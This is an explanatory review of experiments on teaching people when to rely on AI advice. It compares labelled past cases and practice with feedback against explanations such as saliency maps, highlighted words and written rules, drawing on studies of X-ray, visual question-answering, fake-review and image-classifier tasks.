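# Labelled examples or explanations: teaching people when to rely on AI advice

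## What people have to learn about a model, and two ways to teach it

A doctor examines a chest X-ray for pneumothorax, a leak of air around the lung that makes it collapse. An AI system has already processed the X-ray, and its output is "pneumothorax present". The doctor must accept or override that result, and is responsible for the diagnosis either way. Researchers call this AI-assisted decision-making, in which a model gives advice and a person decides. It occurs in medicine, education and business, and much of the research on it is about how to achieve appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

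Knowing the system's overall accuracy is of limited help to the doctor. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (Folke, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used a pneumothorax detector that classified about 90% of films correctly. A radiologist who knows that figure can expect an error on roughly one film in ten, but she doesn't know which one. She needs to know what sort of film the detector gets wrong, and whether the film in front of her is of that sort. She also needs to know how the detector's mistakes overlap with her own, because even a mediocre detector is useful if it fails only on films she finds easy.

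One way to teach her this is to show her past films with the true diagnosis and the detector's diagnosis side by side. A labelled case is a past input shown with both answers. The other way is to explain the detector's output, for instance by colouring the part of the lung that most affected it. An explanation-only interface gives reasons of this kind but no past cases with true answers. Judging which works better is harder than it should be, partly because experimenters have measured quite different things under the names "understanding" and "trust".

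### Three outcomes, twenty X-rays

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, sorted the measures in 32 papers and found that each concerned the true answer, the model's answer, or whether the model was in error. For people working with an AI adviser, these become three tasks: predicting the model's answer before seeing it, certifying the model (approving it for cases like the one shown), and giving their own final answer after seeing the model's. Doing well at one of these tasks is weak evidence of doing well at the others.

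In an example set of 20 films, the AI diagnoses 15 correctly. Twelve of the films show lungs that have never had surgery, and the AI is right on 11 of them. The other eight show lungs after surgery. The AI always reports "pneumothorax present" for these, which happens to be true for four.

Dr Weiss reads every film perfectly but knows nothing about the AI. She assumes that it will answer as she would, a habit called belief projection, and certifies it whenever its answer matches hers. Dr Pell has studied the AI's record and knows about the surgical films, so he certifies it for all non-surgical films and no surgical ones. He reads non-surgical films perfectly, but he guesses on surgical films and gets half of them right.

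| Films | Number | Weiss predicts the AI correctly | Weiss certifies | Weiss's final answer is right | Pell predicts the AI correctly | Pell certifies | Pell's final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surgery, AI right | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| No surgery, AI wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Surgery, AI right | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Surgery, AI wrong | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
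| All | 20 | 15 | 15 | 20 | 19 | 12 | 16 |

Weiss diagnoses every patient correctly but doesn't expect any of the AI's five errors. Pell expects four of the five and still misdiagnoses four patients. He knows that the AI's answer is worthless on a surgical film, but knowing this doesn't tell him the right answer.

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, use three terms for the prediction columns. Fidelity is how often a person correctly predicts what the model will answer, whether or not the model is right: 15 out of 20, or 75%, for Weiss and 95% for Pell. Sensitivity is fidelity on the cases the model gets right, and here both doctors score 15 out of 15. Specificity is fidelity on the cases the model gets wrong, where Weiss scores 0 out of 5 and Pell 4 out of 5. (Doctors use the last two words for the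 accuracy of a diagnostic test. Here they describe the person's predictions of the AI.)

The three numbers are tied together. If *p* is the share of cases the model gets right, then

fidelity = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity.

For Weiss this gives 0.75 × 100% + 0.25 × 0% = 75%. But Yang and colleagues used 50 images that their classifier got right and 100 that it got wrong, and with that mix a person like Weiss would have a fidelity of 33%, worse than someone tossing a coin. Her understanding is the same in both settings, so a fidelity score means little without knowing how often the model was wrong on the test cases. Specificity can also mislead, because in a two-way choice anyone who reads the images badly will "predict" some of the model's errors by accident. The coin-tosser scores 50% on it, while Weiss scores zero. A rise in specificity is therefore good evidence of learning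 only if sensitivity has not fallen.

Certification is hard to score. Folke and colleagues asked radiologists whether they would certify the AI for images similar to the one on the screen, but scored each answer by whether the AI had diagnosed that particular film correctly. By that count, Weiss makes the right call on all 20 films and Pell on only 15. If the AI instead deserves approval for a kind of film when it is right on at least nine in ten of them, Pell is right on all 20 and Weiss on 15. The study's scoring therefore penalises a careful person who refuses approval when the AI was right by luck.

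The accuracy of people's final decisions can rise without anyone getting better at telling good advice from bad. It is still the outcome that experimenters report most often, and Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 16 of the 22 studies they reviewed. A doctor who accepted all 20 of the AI's answers, 15 of them correct, would be right 15 times without showing any discernment. She would also overrely on the AI, meaning follow it when it is wrong, in every case where it erred. Cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start are uninformative too, because the person did not have to choose between two answers. That is one reason why 20 of the 22 studies recorded the person's own answer before revealing the AI's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction for language models. It treats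 the rate at which people switch to the AI's answer as a description of how much they rely on it, and whether they should rely on it as a separate and harder question.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Some saw only its overall advice, while others also saw an explanation, separate advice for each type of input, or both. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% of trials with the overall advice alone to 66.9% with both additions. The gain came entirely from people following the AI more. They followed correct advice on 58.0% of all trials, up from 50.8%, but they also followed wrong advice more often (16.1%, up from 14.1%) and corrected the AI less often (8.9%, down from 10.9%). Someone who accepted all the advice would have relied appropriately on 75% of trials, more than the average in any of the four conditions.

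Real people's results can also differ between tasks, as the two invented doctors' do. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people 24 photographs of food with a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. One group predicted the AI's judgement, and another made the judgement themselves with its help. Both groups saw four similar plates as the explanation for half of the questions and a list of recognised ingredients for the other half. Predictions were 64% correct with either kind of explanation, so the prediction task alone would have shown no difference between them. But when people made their own decisions and the AI was wrong, they got 63% right with the similar plates and only 48% with the ingredient list.

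### What goes on the screen

A labelled case needs the input, the true answer and the model's answer. Some designers add the model's confidence. Folke and colleagues showed radiologists four past X-rays, one at a time, each with its true diagnosis, the AI's classification, the probability the AI had assigned to pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and a coloured overlay. The AI had classified one collapsed lung and one healthy lung correctly, and the other two cases were a false alarm and a miss.

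An example can't teach people about a model's mistakes unless it shows both the model's answer and the correct one. Yang and colleagues showed people two photographs of barns and two of flagpoles, and asked which label a classifier would give to a fifth photograph. Each of the four examples came with the name of its category but not the classifier's answer. Such examples can remind people what a barn looks like, and perhaps hint at which features the classifier uses, but they don't show any of its mistakes.

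Explanations come in more varieties, and the usual one for images is the saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the model. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) asked 1,058 people to guess ages from photographs of faces. In the explanation conditions, people saw the photograph, the model's guess and a saliency map, which for a good model highlighted the eyes and the lines of the face. The experimenters varied the map while keeping the guess the same. People were off by 8.0 years on average with the genuine map, 8.5 with a map from a model that had learned to use the background, 8.7 with random blobs, and 8.4 with no map, and none of these differences was statistically significant. People who see a saliency map still have to work out whether a model that relied on those pixels is likely to be right, and the people in this study mostly couldn't.

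For text, the counterpart is highlighted words. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) chose the words with LIME, which estimates each word's influence by removing words from the input and recording how the output changes. A third form of explanation is a sentence giving reasons. The food experiment used a simple version, which listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and stated whether they pushed the plate over the limit. A language model can now write such a sentence for any answer, including a wrong one.

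Timing matters as well as content. During onboarding, the training phase before a doctor starts to work with an AI, she can read through a set of labelled cases. She can also practise with feedback, committing to an answer on each case before she sees the true answer and the AI's. Both methods depend on her remembering the lesson and recognising when it applies. Alternatively, the interface can show her similar cases as she makes each decision, so she has less to remember but must spend time looking at them on every case.

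Mozannar and colleagues built their onboarding around practice. In each round, people answered a question about a passage or pressed a button to let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, looked at two contrasting questions, and wrote their own rule about when to trust the AI. After nine rounds, they took a test of 15 questions without feedback. The food experiment showed people the four plates as they made their decision, but not the AI's answers to those plates. Folke and colleagues also gave examples at the moment of decision, showing four labelled X-rays with each new film. A program chose the four so that a copy of the detector's decision rule, fitted only to them, would classify the new film the same way the detector did.

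In education research, a worked example is strictly something the learner studies and does not solve, so the term does not fit all of these. Atkinson, Derry and colleagues (2000), in *Learning from Examples*, define it as an expert's solution to a problem "for a learner to study". In one of their examples, the problem is to find the chance of drawing a red ball and then a white one from a box of three red balls and two white ones, without putting the first ball back. The solution multiplies the chance of red on the first draw (3/5) by the chance of white on the second (2/4) to get 3/10. Bichler, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism*, list the same parts (a problem, the solution steps and the solution) and compare students who had worked examples with students who tried to solve the problems without them.

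A labelled case is the closest equivalent to a worked example in AI training, but it has no steps between the input and the answers, and one of its two answers may be wrong. A bigger problem for the comparison is that most AI studies make people answer each case first. The nine practice questions that Mozannar and colleagues set are closer to problem-solving with feedback than to worked examples. People viewed some cases without having to solve them only in another arm of the experiment, where nine of those cases had highlighted words. Evidence that students learn well from worked examples therefore applies only loosely to labelled cases.

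### What a fair test compares

Suppose a hospital already displays saliency maps and wants to know whether labelled cases would add anything. It should randomly assign radiologists from one pool to two versions of the training, and give both groups the same detector and the same maps. Both groups should practise on the same films, with the AI's answer and the map on display, because any gain might otherwise come from extra time spent with the detector. Only one group should also see the true diagnosis. The hospital should then test both groups on the same new films, with the same information on the screen, and record predictions, certifications and final diagnoses separately.

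Existing experiments fall short of this in different ways. In the study by Mozannar and colleagues, only the untaught group could see the AI's answers during the test, so comparing its scores with those of the taught groups mixes the effect of teaching with the effect of seeing the answers. Folke and colleagues came closer on certification, where the same eight participants judged some films with a saliency map alone and others with a map plus four labelled cases, in random order. But all eight had already completed a round of prediction with labelled cases and feedback, so they had seen the detector's errors before they judged any film with the map alone. The prediction task had no map-only condition.

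## Predicting an image question-answering model: practice with feedback against explanations

One of the earliest experiments in this area came fairly close to a fair test of feedback, though not of explanations. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) trained members of the public to predict the behaviour of a model that answers questions about photographs (visual question answering). They found that practice with feedback made the model more predictable and that explanations did not. Their revised version, published in 2018, reached the same conclusion.

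### A model with odd habits

The model was competitive for its time but is now outdated. Given a photograph and a question, it picked one of 1,000 preset answers. It answered 62.2% of the questions on a standard test correctly, compared with 83.3% for humans.

Many of the model's mistakes followed patterns. It tended to answer "2" when asked how many of something a picture contained. When asked the colour of a small object, such as a soda can, it might give the main colour of the scene. It often called bananas "yellow" whatever the photograph showed. The model also had no way to decline a question, so if asked what the people were doing in a picture without people, it would name something people might plausibly do there.

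People who had never seen the model at work overestimated it. When 88 of them predicted whether it would be right on 1,000 pairs of pictures and questions, they expected it to succeed 75% of the time, but it succeeded on 62%. Their predictions were correct 59.9% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always predicted success. They were especially overoptimistic about counting questions. This looks like belief projection, because people find counting easy.

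### Will it be right, and what will it answer?

Chandrasekaran and colleagues used two tasks. In failure prediction, a participant sees a photograph and a question, and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. The model's answer is hidden, because participants could otherwise check it against the photograph. In knowledge prediction, the participant tries to pick the model's exact answer from its list of 1,000. The score on this task is fidelity, but lucky guesses hardly affect it because there are so many options.

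For the training experiment, the researchers chose seven questions, including "Is it raining?" and "What color is the umbrella?", and 100 photographs for each. Each participant worked on one question, with 50 photographs for training and the other 50 for the test. During training, people in the feedback group predicted either whether the model would be right (failure prediction) or what it would answer (knowledge prediction), and were immediately shown the result. They could also see a running score and scroll back through earlier pictures. The test had no feedback or score. The comparison group saw all 100 photographs without feedback, so extra time with the pictures can't explain a difference between the groups.

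These practice items differed slightly from labelled cases, because people doing failure prediction never saw the model's answer and people doing knowledge prediction never saw an official true answer. They could usually work out the true answer from the photograph, which a radiologist with a difficult film can't do. But in knowledge prediction there was often no true answer, because the researchers paired questions with random photographs. By an earlier estimate, about 79% of such pairings make no sense.

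### What fifty rounds of feedback taught

Each condition had 14 people per task, two for each question. (Chandrasekaran and colleagues give 28 as the number of people in the comparison of feedback with no feedback, but their design requires 56, and their overall total of 415 participants only adds up with 56.)

| Training condition | Failure prediction, test accuracy | Knowledge prediction, test accuracy |
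|---|---|---|
| No feedback, no explanation | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| Feedback | 75.8% | 51.1% |
| Feedback on groups of pictures | not run | 41.6% |
| Feedback and confidence bars | no significant gain over feedback | no significant gain over feedback |
| Feedback and attention maps | no significant gain over feedback | no significant gain over feedback |
| Feedback and Grad-CAM maps | no significant gain over feedback | no significant gain over feedback |
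| Explanation without feedback | not run | not run |

Feedback added 13 percentage points in failure prediction, where always predicting success would have scored 58.3%. In knowledge prediction it added 30 points. Part of that second gain could have come from learning only the model's most common answer to the question ("no" for rain, "kitchen" for rooms), since giving that answer every time would have scored 31.4%. The people with feedback scored about 20 points higher than that, so they must also have learned which pictures went with which answers.

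However, people who practised on umbrellas also took a test on umbrellas, and the experiment didn't check whether they had learned anything about how the model handled animals or rooms. This set-up is closer to a pneumothorax detector, which answers the same question about every X-ray, than to a general-purpose assistant.

The third row of the table is about how to present examples. People practised on montages of 4 to 16 pictures for which the model had given the same answer, and guessed that answer. The montages made the patterns easier to spot, and people got 68.7% right during training, against 49.3% with single pictures. But on the test, which used single pictures, they did worse than people who had trained on single pictures, so training scores were a poor sign of how much people had learned. The researchers suggest that looking for what the pictures had in common interfered with learning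 to read an individual picture.

### Explanations on top of feedback

Another 84 people received feedback together with one of three kinds of explanation. Some saw a bar chart of the model's confidence in its five most likely answers, but not the answers. Others saw attention maps, which coloured the parts of the photograph and the words of the question according to the weight the model had put on them. The rest saw maps made with Grad-CAM, a method that traces the model's top answer back to the image regions that contributed most to it. All 84 had the whole training phase to learn how to use the explanations.

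None of the explanations produced a statistically significant gain over feedback alone on either task, and in some cases people did worse. While piloting the tasks, the researchers had found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. One participant complained that "looking at the right spot doesn't always mean she will guess correctly". ("She" was the model, which the experimenters had named Vicki.)

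The experiment would probably have detected an effect of explanations as large as that of feedback, but it could well have missed a benefit of 3 or 4 points. Each condition had 14 people making 50 test predictions each, or 700 predictions in total. Even if all the participants were equally skilled, chance alone could easily put two groups of this size 4 points apart in failure prediction, and differences in skill add further variation.

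Chandrasekaran and colleagues also built automatic failure predictors for comparison. A cut-off on the model's confidence in its top answer and a cut-off on how spread out its probabilities were each gave correct predictions 60% of the time. A small neural network that received only the picture and the question reached 65%. Another, which received the probabilities of all 1,000 answers, reached 81%. The networks trained on about 81,000 examples, whereas the people who reached 75.8% had seen 50.

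These figures suggest why the confidence bars didn't help. The obvious way to read them, trusting the model when the top bar is tall, was barely better than always predicting success. The probabilities contained a good deal of information about failure, but a chart of five bars conveyed it poorly.

### The missing condition

The experiment can show that feedback helps and that these explanations add little or nothing to it. But everyone who saw an explanation also received feedback, so it can't show that feedback works better than explanations alone. The researchers acknowledged this in a footnote and left the question to future work. The maps may have been useless, or they may have taught people something that 50 rounds of feedback would have taught them anyway. The difference matters to a hospital that has saliency maps but no films with confirmed diagnoses to use for feedback.

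Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions*, came close to filling the gap. They used failure prediction with a newer model built on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and the procedure they describe has no feedback. People predicted correctly 57.2% of the time without an explanation and 56.9% with attention maps. So the evidence favours "useless" over "redundant", at least for this kind of map.

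They also found that this happened because people expected the model to be right when the map highlighted the relevant part of the picture, but the maps matched the places where humans look almost equally well whether the model was right (a correlation of 0.32) or wrong (0.31). In one example, the model was asked what kind of truck a picture showed. The map correctly highlighted the truck, but the model answered "pickup" when it was a dump truck.

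Ray and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the model's failures, and highlighted the regions behind those predictions. When people saw these "error maps" next to improved attention maps, their accuracy rose to about 60%. With one version, they did 11 points better when the model was wrong and 4 points worse when it was right, so they had partly become more suspicious of the model in general. Another version brought smaller gains in both cases. The second network was about 70% accurate, which suggests that people would have done better to follow its predictions than to interpret its maps.

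Explanations did better in an experiment that gave participants feedback. In *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering*, Alipour, Schulze and colleagues (2020) divided 90 people into six groups and, after each prediction they made, showed them the true answer and the model's five most likely answers. The groups with explanations were better than the control group at predicting whether the model would answer correctly, mainly on questions it got wrong.

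The study has several limitations. Participants did as many trials as they could in up to an hour, and the control group averaged 275 trials, against 56 for the group that saw every kind of explanation. People with explanations therefore spent much longer on each trial, although some of that time went on rating the explanations. Some explanations also used human-written descriptions of the picture, which a working system would not normally have. The significance test treated all 10,513 trials as independent, although they came from only 90 people. The study also found that, when the model was wrong, people predicted worse on the trials where they had rated the explanation more helpful.

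Explanations might still help with tasks other than prediction. In *Towards natural human-AI interactions in vision and language*, Chandrasekaran (2019) reports evidence that lay people can work more effectively with a neural network on a shared task when they have access to explanations.

### What newer models changed

Modern vision-language models, which take in images and text and write free-form answers, are far more capable than the 2017 model, but they still make some of the same kinds of mistakes. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that they miscount when a picture has been altered to contradict what they have memorised, for example by giving an animal the wrong number of legs. One of the models miscounted even though its attention was on the right part of the picture. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports more generally that models often attend to the right evidence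 and still give the wrong answer. In such cases, an attention map would reassure the user about a wrong answer.

More direct tests gave similar results. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), measures of where a model's attention fell were almost uncorrelated with whether its answer was correct. A classifier trained on 11 such measures was only 52–55% accurate, though a more elaborate one, for a single type of model, had some predictive power. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also found that the sharpness of attention maps was uninformative. Small classifiers that used the model's internal activations scored much higher, up to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This resembles the 2017 result, in which a network could predict failures from the model's full output but the explanations didn't help people do so.

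If a computer can estimate how reliable an answer is, the interface can show that estimate. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge a vision-language model's answers without seeing the picture, as a blind user would have to. Everyone saw the model's written explanation. Some also saw a score based on whether the explanation matched the picture and ruled out the other answers. On one set of questions, the best version of the score raised people's accuracy by 11.1 points over the explanation alone, and they believed wrong answers less often. Random scores did not produce the same gain. When the researchers relabelled the real score as generic "AI confidence", people did about as well, so they seem to have used it as a plain reliability rating.

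Written explanations have done better than heat maps in a text-only version of knowledge prediction. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. For instance, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second might be about a sports car. People predicted more accurately when they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, even without feedback. A written explanation can state a fact that also bears on the next question, such as how fast a cheetah runs, whereas a heat map only marks part of an image. The format of the explanation also seems to matter. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared a model's own reasons with descriptions of the input features that had influenced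 it, and found that the benefit varied with the model and the format. However, the predictor was another language model, not a person.

The two newer experiments with human participants didn't include practice with feedback, so they also leave the 2017 question open. Other experimenters studied feedback without explanations again in 2026.

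## Spotting fake hotel reviews after ten labelled examples

The image question-answering experiments showed that practice with feedback can work, but it takes time. Reading written guidance may be quicker. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) gave some people ten labelled cases and others six written rules. With the best version of each approach, people scored about six percentage points higher than those with no training. However, the experiment mainly measured how well people did the task themselves, not how well they could predict the model.

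### A task that models do better than people

The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The data consisted of 800 genuine TripAdvisor reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and 800 fakes written by crowd workers who had imagined a stay. Lai and colleagues trained two models on 80% of the reviews and kept the rest for testing. The simple model, a linear support vector machine (SVM), gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. It was right on 86.3% of the test reviews, while BERT, a much more complex neural network, was right on 90.9%. People without training are barely better than chance at this task.

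True answers are more valuable here than in the image experiments, because nobody can tell from a review whether its writer stayed at the hotel. Lai and colleagues distinguish between models that emulate human judgement and models that discover patterns people don't know about. With the second kind, a person who studies the model's reasons might learn to do the task better or pick up a quirk of the data.

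### Ten reviews or six rules

In the tutorial with labelled cases, people first judged whether a review was genuine or fake. The screen then showed the true label, the model's label, and the ten words in the review that most influenced the model's label. Words the model associated with fake reviews were red, those it associated with genuine ones were green, and darker shades meant stronger associations. In a review that began "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!", the red words included "Chicago", "my" and "will", while "on", "that" and "very" were green. People had to stay on this screen for at least ten seconds.

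The six written rules came from published research on the same kind of reviews. According to these rules, fake reviews focus more on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a vacation. They are also more emotional and have more verbs, superlatives and phrases like "what a lovely day". Genuine reviews give more concrete details, especially about location and the layout of the room. People had to spend at least 30 seconds on the list. Another group read the rules both before and after working through ten cases.

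No group saw the labels without the coloured words. The experiment therefore compares written rules with labelled cases plus explanations, and can't show what people would have learned from the labels alone.

### Three ways to choose the examples

Lai and colleagues chose the ten reviews at random for one group. For other groups, they used SP-LIME or a rule based on spaced repetition, both of which select reviews using the words that influence the model's predictions.

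Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced SP-LIME together with LIME, the method that Mozannar and colleagues used to highlight words. LIME runs the model on many copies of a review with random words deleted, and looks for a simple formula *g*, which adds up weights for a small number of words, that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

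Here *f*(*z*) is the model's output for copy *z*, and π(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the original review. The weights in *g* are the explanation. They describe how the model treats this review and very similar ones, but not necessarily how it treats different reviews.

SP-LIME then picks a varied set of explained cases. It scores each word's importance as the square root of its total weight across all the reviews, and looks for the set of reviews whose highlighted words have the greatest combined importance, counting each word once. Checking every set would take too long, so the program adds reviews one at a time, always choosing the one that raises the total most. The result is always at least 63% of the best possible total. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that the method can require a lot of computation because it needs a LIME explanation for every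 case in the dataset. With the SVM, Lai and colleagues could use the model's own word weights instead.

Spaced repetition comes from education research, which has found that people remember material better when they see it again after a gap. Lai and colleagues devised a rule that counts a word only if it is highlighted in two examples at least three places apart, such as the first and the fourth.

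Suppose there are only three reviews, and every highlighted word has a weight of 1:

| Review | Highlighted words |
|---|---|
| A | Chicago, my, husband |
| B | Chicago, my |
| C | bathroom |

"Chicago" and "my" each appear twice, so each has an importance of √2, or about 1.41. The other two words each have an importance of 1. If SP-LIME can pick two reviews, it picks A and C, which together cover all four words and score 4.83. The other two pairs each score 3.83, and adding B to a set that already contains A does not raise the score.

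Review B is essential for spaced repetition. With only three reviews, the required gap has to shrink from three places to two. The order A, C, B then scores 2.83, because the words "Chicago" and "my" return after a gap, while A, B, C scores zero. Neither method takes account of what the learner already believes, though some later methods do.

Earlier work gave some reason to expect careful selection to help. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between two text classifiers after seeing six documents with explanations. One classifier scored higher on the standard test (94.0% against 88.6%), but it relied on clues such as email headers and did worse on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). People chose the classifier that did better on new pages more often when SP-LIME had selected the documents than when they were chosen at random.

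### No clear winner among the tutorials

In Experiment 1, Lai and colleagues randomly assigned 480 online workers to six groups of 80. After any training, each person judged 20 new reviews with no help from the model. Lai (2022), in *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making*, gives the exact results:

| Training | Test accuracy | Found it useful | Average length of session |
|---|---|---|---|
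| None | 54.6% | not asked | 10.0 minutes |
| Written rules | 60.4% | 80.0% | 14.5 minutes |
| Random examples | 60.9% | 61.3% | 17.9 minutes |
| Examples chosen by SP-LIME | 57.8% | 72.5% | 18.1 minutes |
| Examples chosen by spaced repetition | 57.9% | 65.0% | 19.4 minutes |
| Spaced repetition and written rules | 59.2% | 90.0% | 18.6 minutes |

Only the random examples and the written rules produced a statistically significant gain over no training, and no tutorial was significantly better than another. Lai and colleagues had predicted that examples would beat rules, that selected examples would beat random ones, and that the combination would do best. The results supported none of these predictions.

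The tutorials may still have differed in quality, since chance could easily put groups of this size three points apart. But the results give no reason to prefer the elaborate selection methods to a random draw, and the rules achieved about the same accuracy as the random examples in less time. People's opinions of their training were a poor guide to what worked, since the group with the highest accuracy was the least likely to call its training useful.

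### Coloured words during the test

People might have understood the patterns but been unable to remember them. In Experiment 2, another 480 people all took the combined tutorial and then received different amounts of help with the 20 test reviews. Those with no help scored 60.4%. Those with single-colour highlights, which marked the important words but not whether they suggested a fake or genuine review, scored 57.8%. With red and green highlights, accuracy rose to 70.7%. It was 72.3% when the model's answer was added, and 70.5% when the written rules were added as well. People who were also told that the model was about 86% accurate scored 74.0%, which was not significantly better than with red and green highlights alone.

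The coloured highlights come close to giving away the model's answer, although Lai and colleagues saw an advantage in them because people could do well without being told that answer. The SVM adds up word weights, so it probably classifies a review full of dark red words as fake. Some of the ten-point gain may therefore have come from people following the model rather than from anything they had learned. Accuracy was also much the same as in Lai and Tan's earlier *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), where people had only a minimal introduction to the task instead of a tutorial.

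The thesis also reports that when people saw the model's answer and coloured highlights, they agreed with 77.5% of its correct answers and 61.1% of its wrong ones. When they also saw the rules and the accuracy statement, they agreed with 80.7% of correct answers and 70.5% of wrong ones. People had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they accepted most of the bad advice. They would have been right about 86% of the time if they had always followed the model, and only 26 of the 320 people with coloured highlights scored higher than the model on the 20 reviews they judged.

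Everyone in Experiment 2 had training, so it can't show how much the training contributed. Experiment 3 can. It gave highlights during the test to 480 new people, half of whom had first worked through ten examples chosen by spaced repetition. The highlights came from the SVM, or from BERT by one of two methods:

| Source of the highlights | Accuracy without training | Accuracy with training |
|---|---|---|
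| SVM word weights | 64.1% | 72.8% |
| BERT, explained by LIME | 59.2% | 64.9% |
| BERT, attention | 54.1% | 58.2% |

Training had a statistically significant effect, and so did the source of the highlights. People did best with highlights from the SVM, although BERT was the more accurate model. One likely reason is that the SVM gives a word the same weight in every review. If "Chicago" is red in one review, it is red wherever it is highlighted, so people can apply what they learn from one review to the next. LIME instead calculates new weights for each review. The attention highlights had only one colour, because attention doesn't show which answer a word favours.

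The 8.7-point gain with the SVM was larger than any in Experiment 1. People may have learned about fake reviews from the ten examples, but they may also have learned how to read the colours and that the colours were usually right.

### Ten examples without a mistake

The model happened to have classified all ten tutorial examples correctly. Lai and colleagues explain in a footnote that the examples came from the model's training data, on which it made fewer mistakes than on new reviews. Ten random reviews from the test set would have included at least one error about 77% of the time (1 − 0.863¹⁰).

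People saw the model get all ten examples right, so they had no chance to learn what its failures looked like. That is a serious flaw for anyone who wants to know when to rely on the model, and it may be one reason people later accepted most of its wrong answers. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorials didn't establish proper trust in the model, and recommend that future ones cover its weaknesses as well as its strengths.

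Ribeiro and colleagues did include mistakes in a small experiment with a deliberately bad image classifier. It labelled animals as wolves if there was snow in the picture and as huskies otherwise. They showed 27 people ten photographs with the classifier's answers, two of them wrong, and then showed the same photographs again with the regions that influenced the classifier marked. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. Some people found the cause from the mistakes alone, and the explanations helped many others find it. A second look at the photographs may have helped too, and few real models have such an obvious flaw.

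The other limitation is that the experiment measured how well people spotted fakes, which they can do well without knowing anything about the model. *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, a later experiment with hotel reviews, asked people to predict a model's answers and to edit reviews to lower the model's confidence in its original answer. It showed highlights only during training. With a simple linear model, people who had seen the word weights lowered its confidence more than people who had trained without explanations. They had therefore learned something about the model that they could still use once the highlights were gone.

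### "Chicago is deceptive"

Before the main experiments, Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 engineering students as they went through the tutorials and judged reviews aloud. Of the 12 who had seen labelled examples, seven relied on memorised words or simple pattern-matching. One recited, "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive".

All 12 students were confused about why the model had picked these words, and invented reasons to help them remember. Some of their theories were good. One student noticed that a fake review offered nothing specific, which is close to one of the written rules. Another decided that nobody would bother to write more than five lines. All eight students who had read the rules remembered and used a few, but those who had only the rules found the list too long to memorise.

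A sensible explanation for "Chicago" is that people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city, whereas people who were there can mention particular streets and places. A person who knows this, rather than just having memorised the word "Chicago", can apply it to a hotel in Houston. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, found that general patterns also helped a classifier judge reviews from other cities. When they trained it on the words of the Chicago reviews, it was 74.0% accurate on reviews from three other cities. Accuracy rose to 77.9% when they added scores for how well each review fitted nine general patterns, such as naming the hotel and the city.

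Qu and colleagues also report an online study with 220 participants. People who received written reasons for the telltale words were significantly better at spotting fakes without AI help than people who saw only the words.

Language models had written the nine patterns from a list of 30 telltale words, a job that once required researchers. Patterns written from labelled reviews worked less well. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, classified 66.9% of the Chicago reviews correctly with no guidance, 69.6% with the patterns from the word list, and 62.7% with patterns it had written after reading 60 labelled reviews.

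Rules of this kind can be plausible but misleading. The AI agents in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) produced the rule that fake hotel reviews contain more intensifiers, such as "very". But "very" was one of the green words in the 2020 tutorial.

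## Predicting an image classifier from chosen examples and saliency maps

The hotel-review tutorials always combined examples with explanations, but Yang and colleagues varied the two separately. In their 2021 experiment, 631 people made 94,582 predictions about an image classifier after seeing example photographs, saliency maps, both or neither. The maps accounted for most of the effect, improving people's predictions when the classifier was wrong but worsening them when it was right.

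### 150 photographs without feedback

The classifier was a version of ResNet-50, a neural network from 2016 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. The instructions described it as a robot that sometimes makes mistakes. On each of 150 trials, participants saw a photograph and two categories, and guessed which one the robot would choose. One option was always the true category. The other was the classifier's answer if it had got the photograph wrong, or a category it often confused with the true one if it had got the photograph right.

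The classifier was wrong on 100 of the 150 photographs. Participants didn't know this and couldn't find out, because they received no feedback. In the image question-answering experiment, participants learned from fifty rounds of feedback. Here, any gain had to come from the help shown next to each photograph. That help stayed on the screen throughout, so the experiment can't show whether people would have predicted any better after it was removed.

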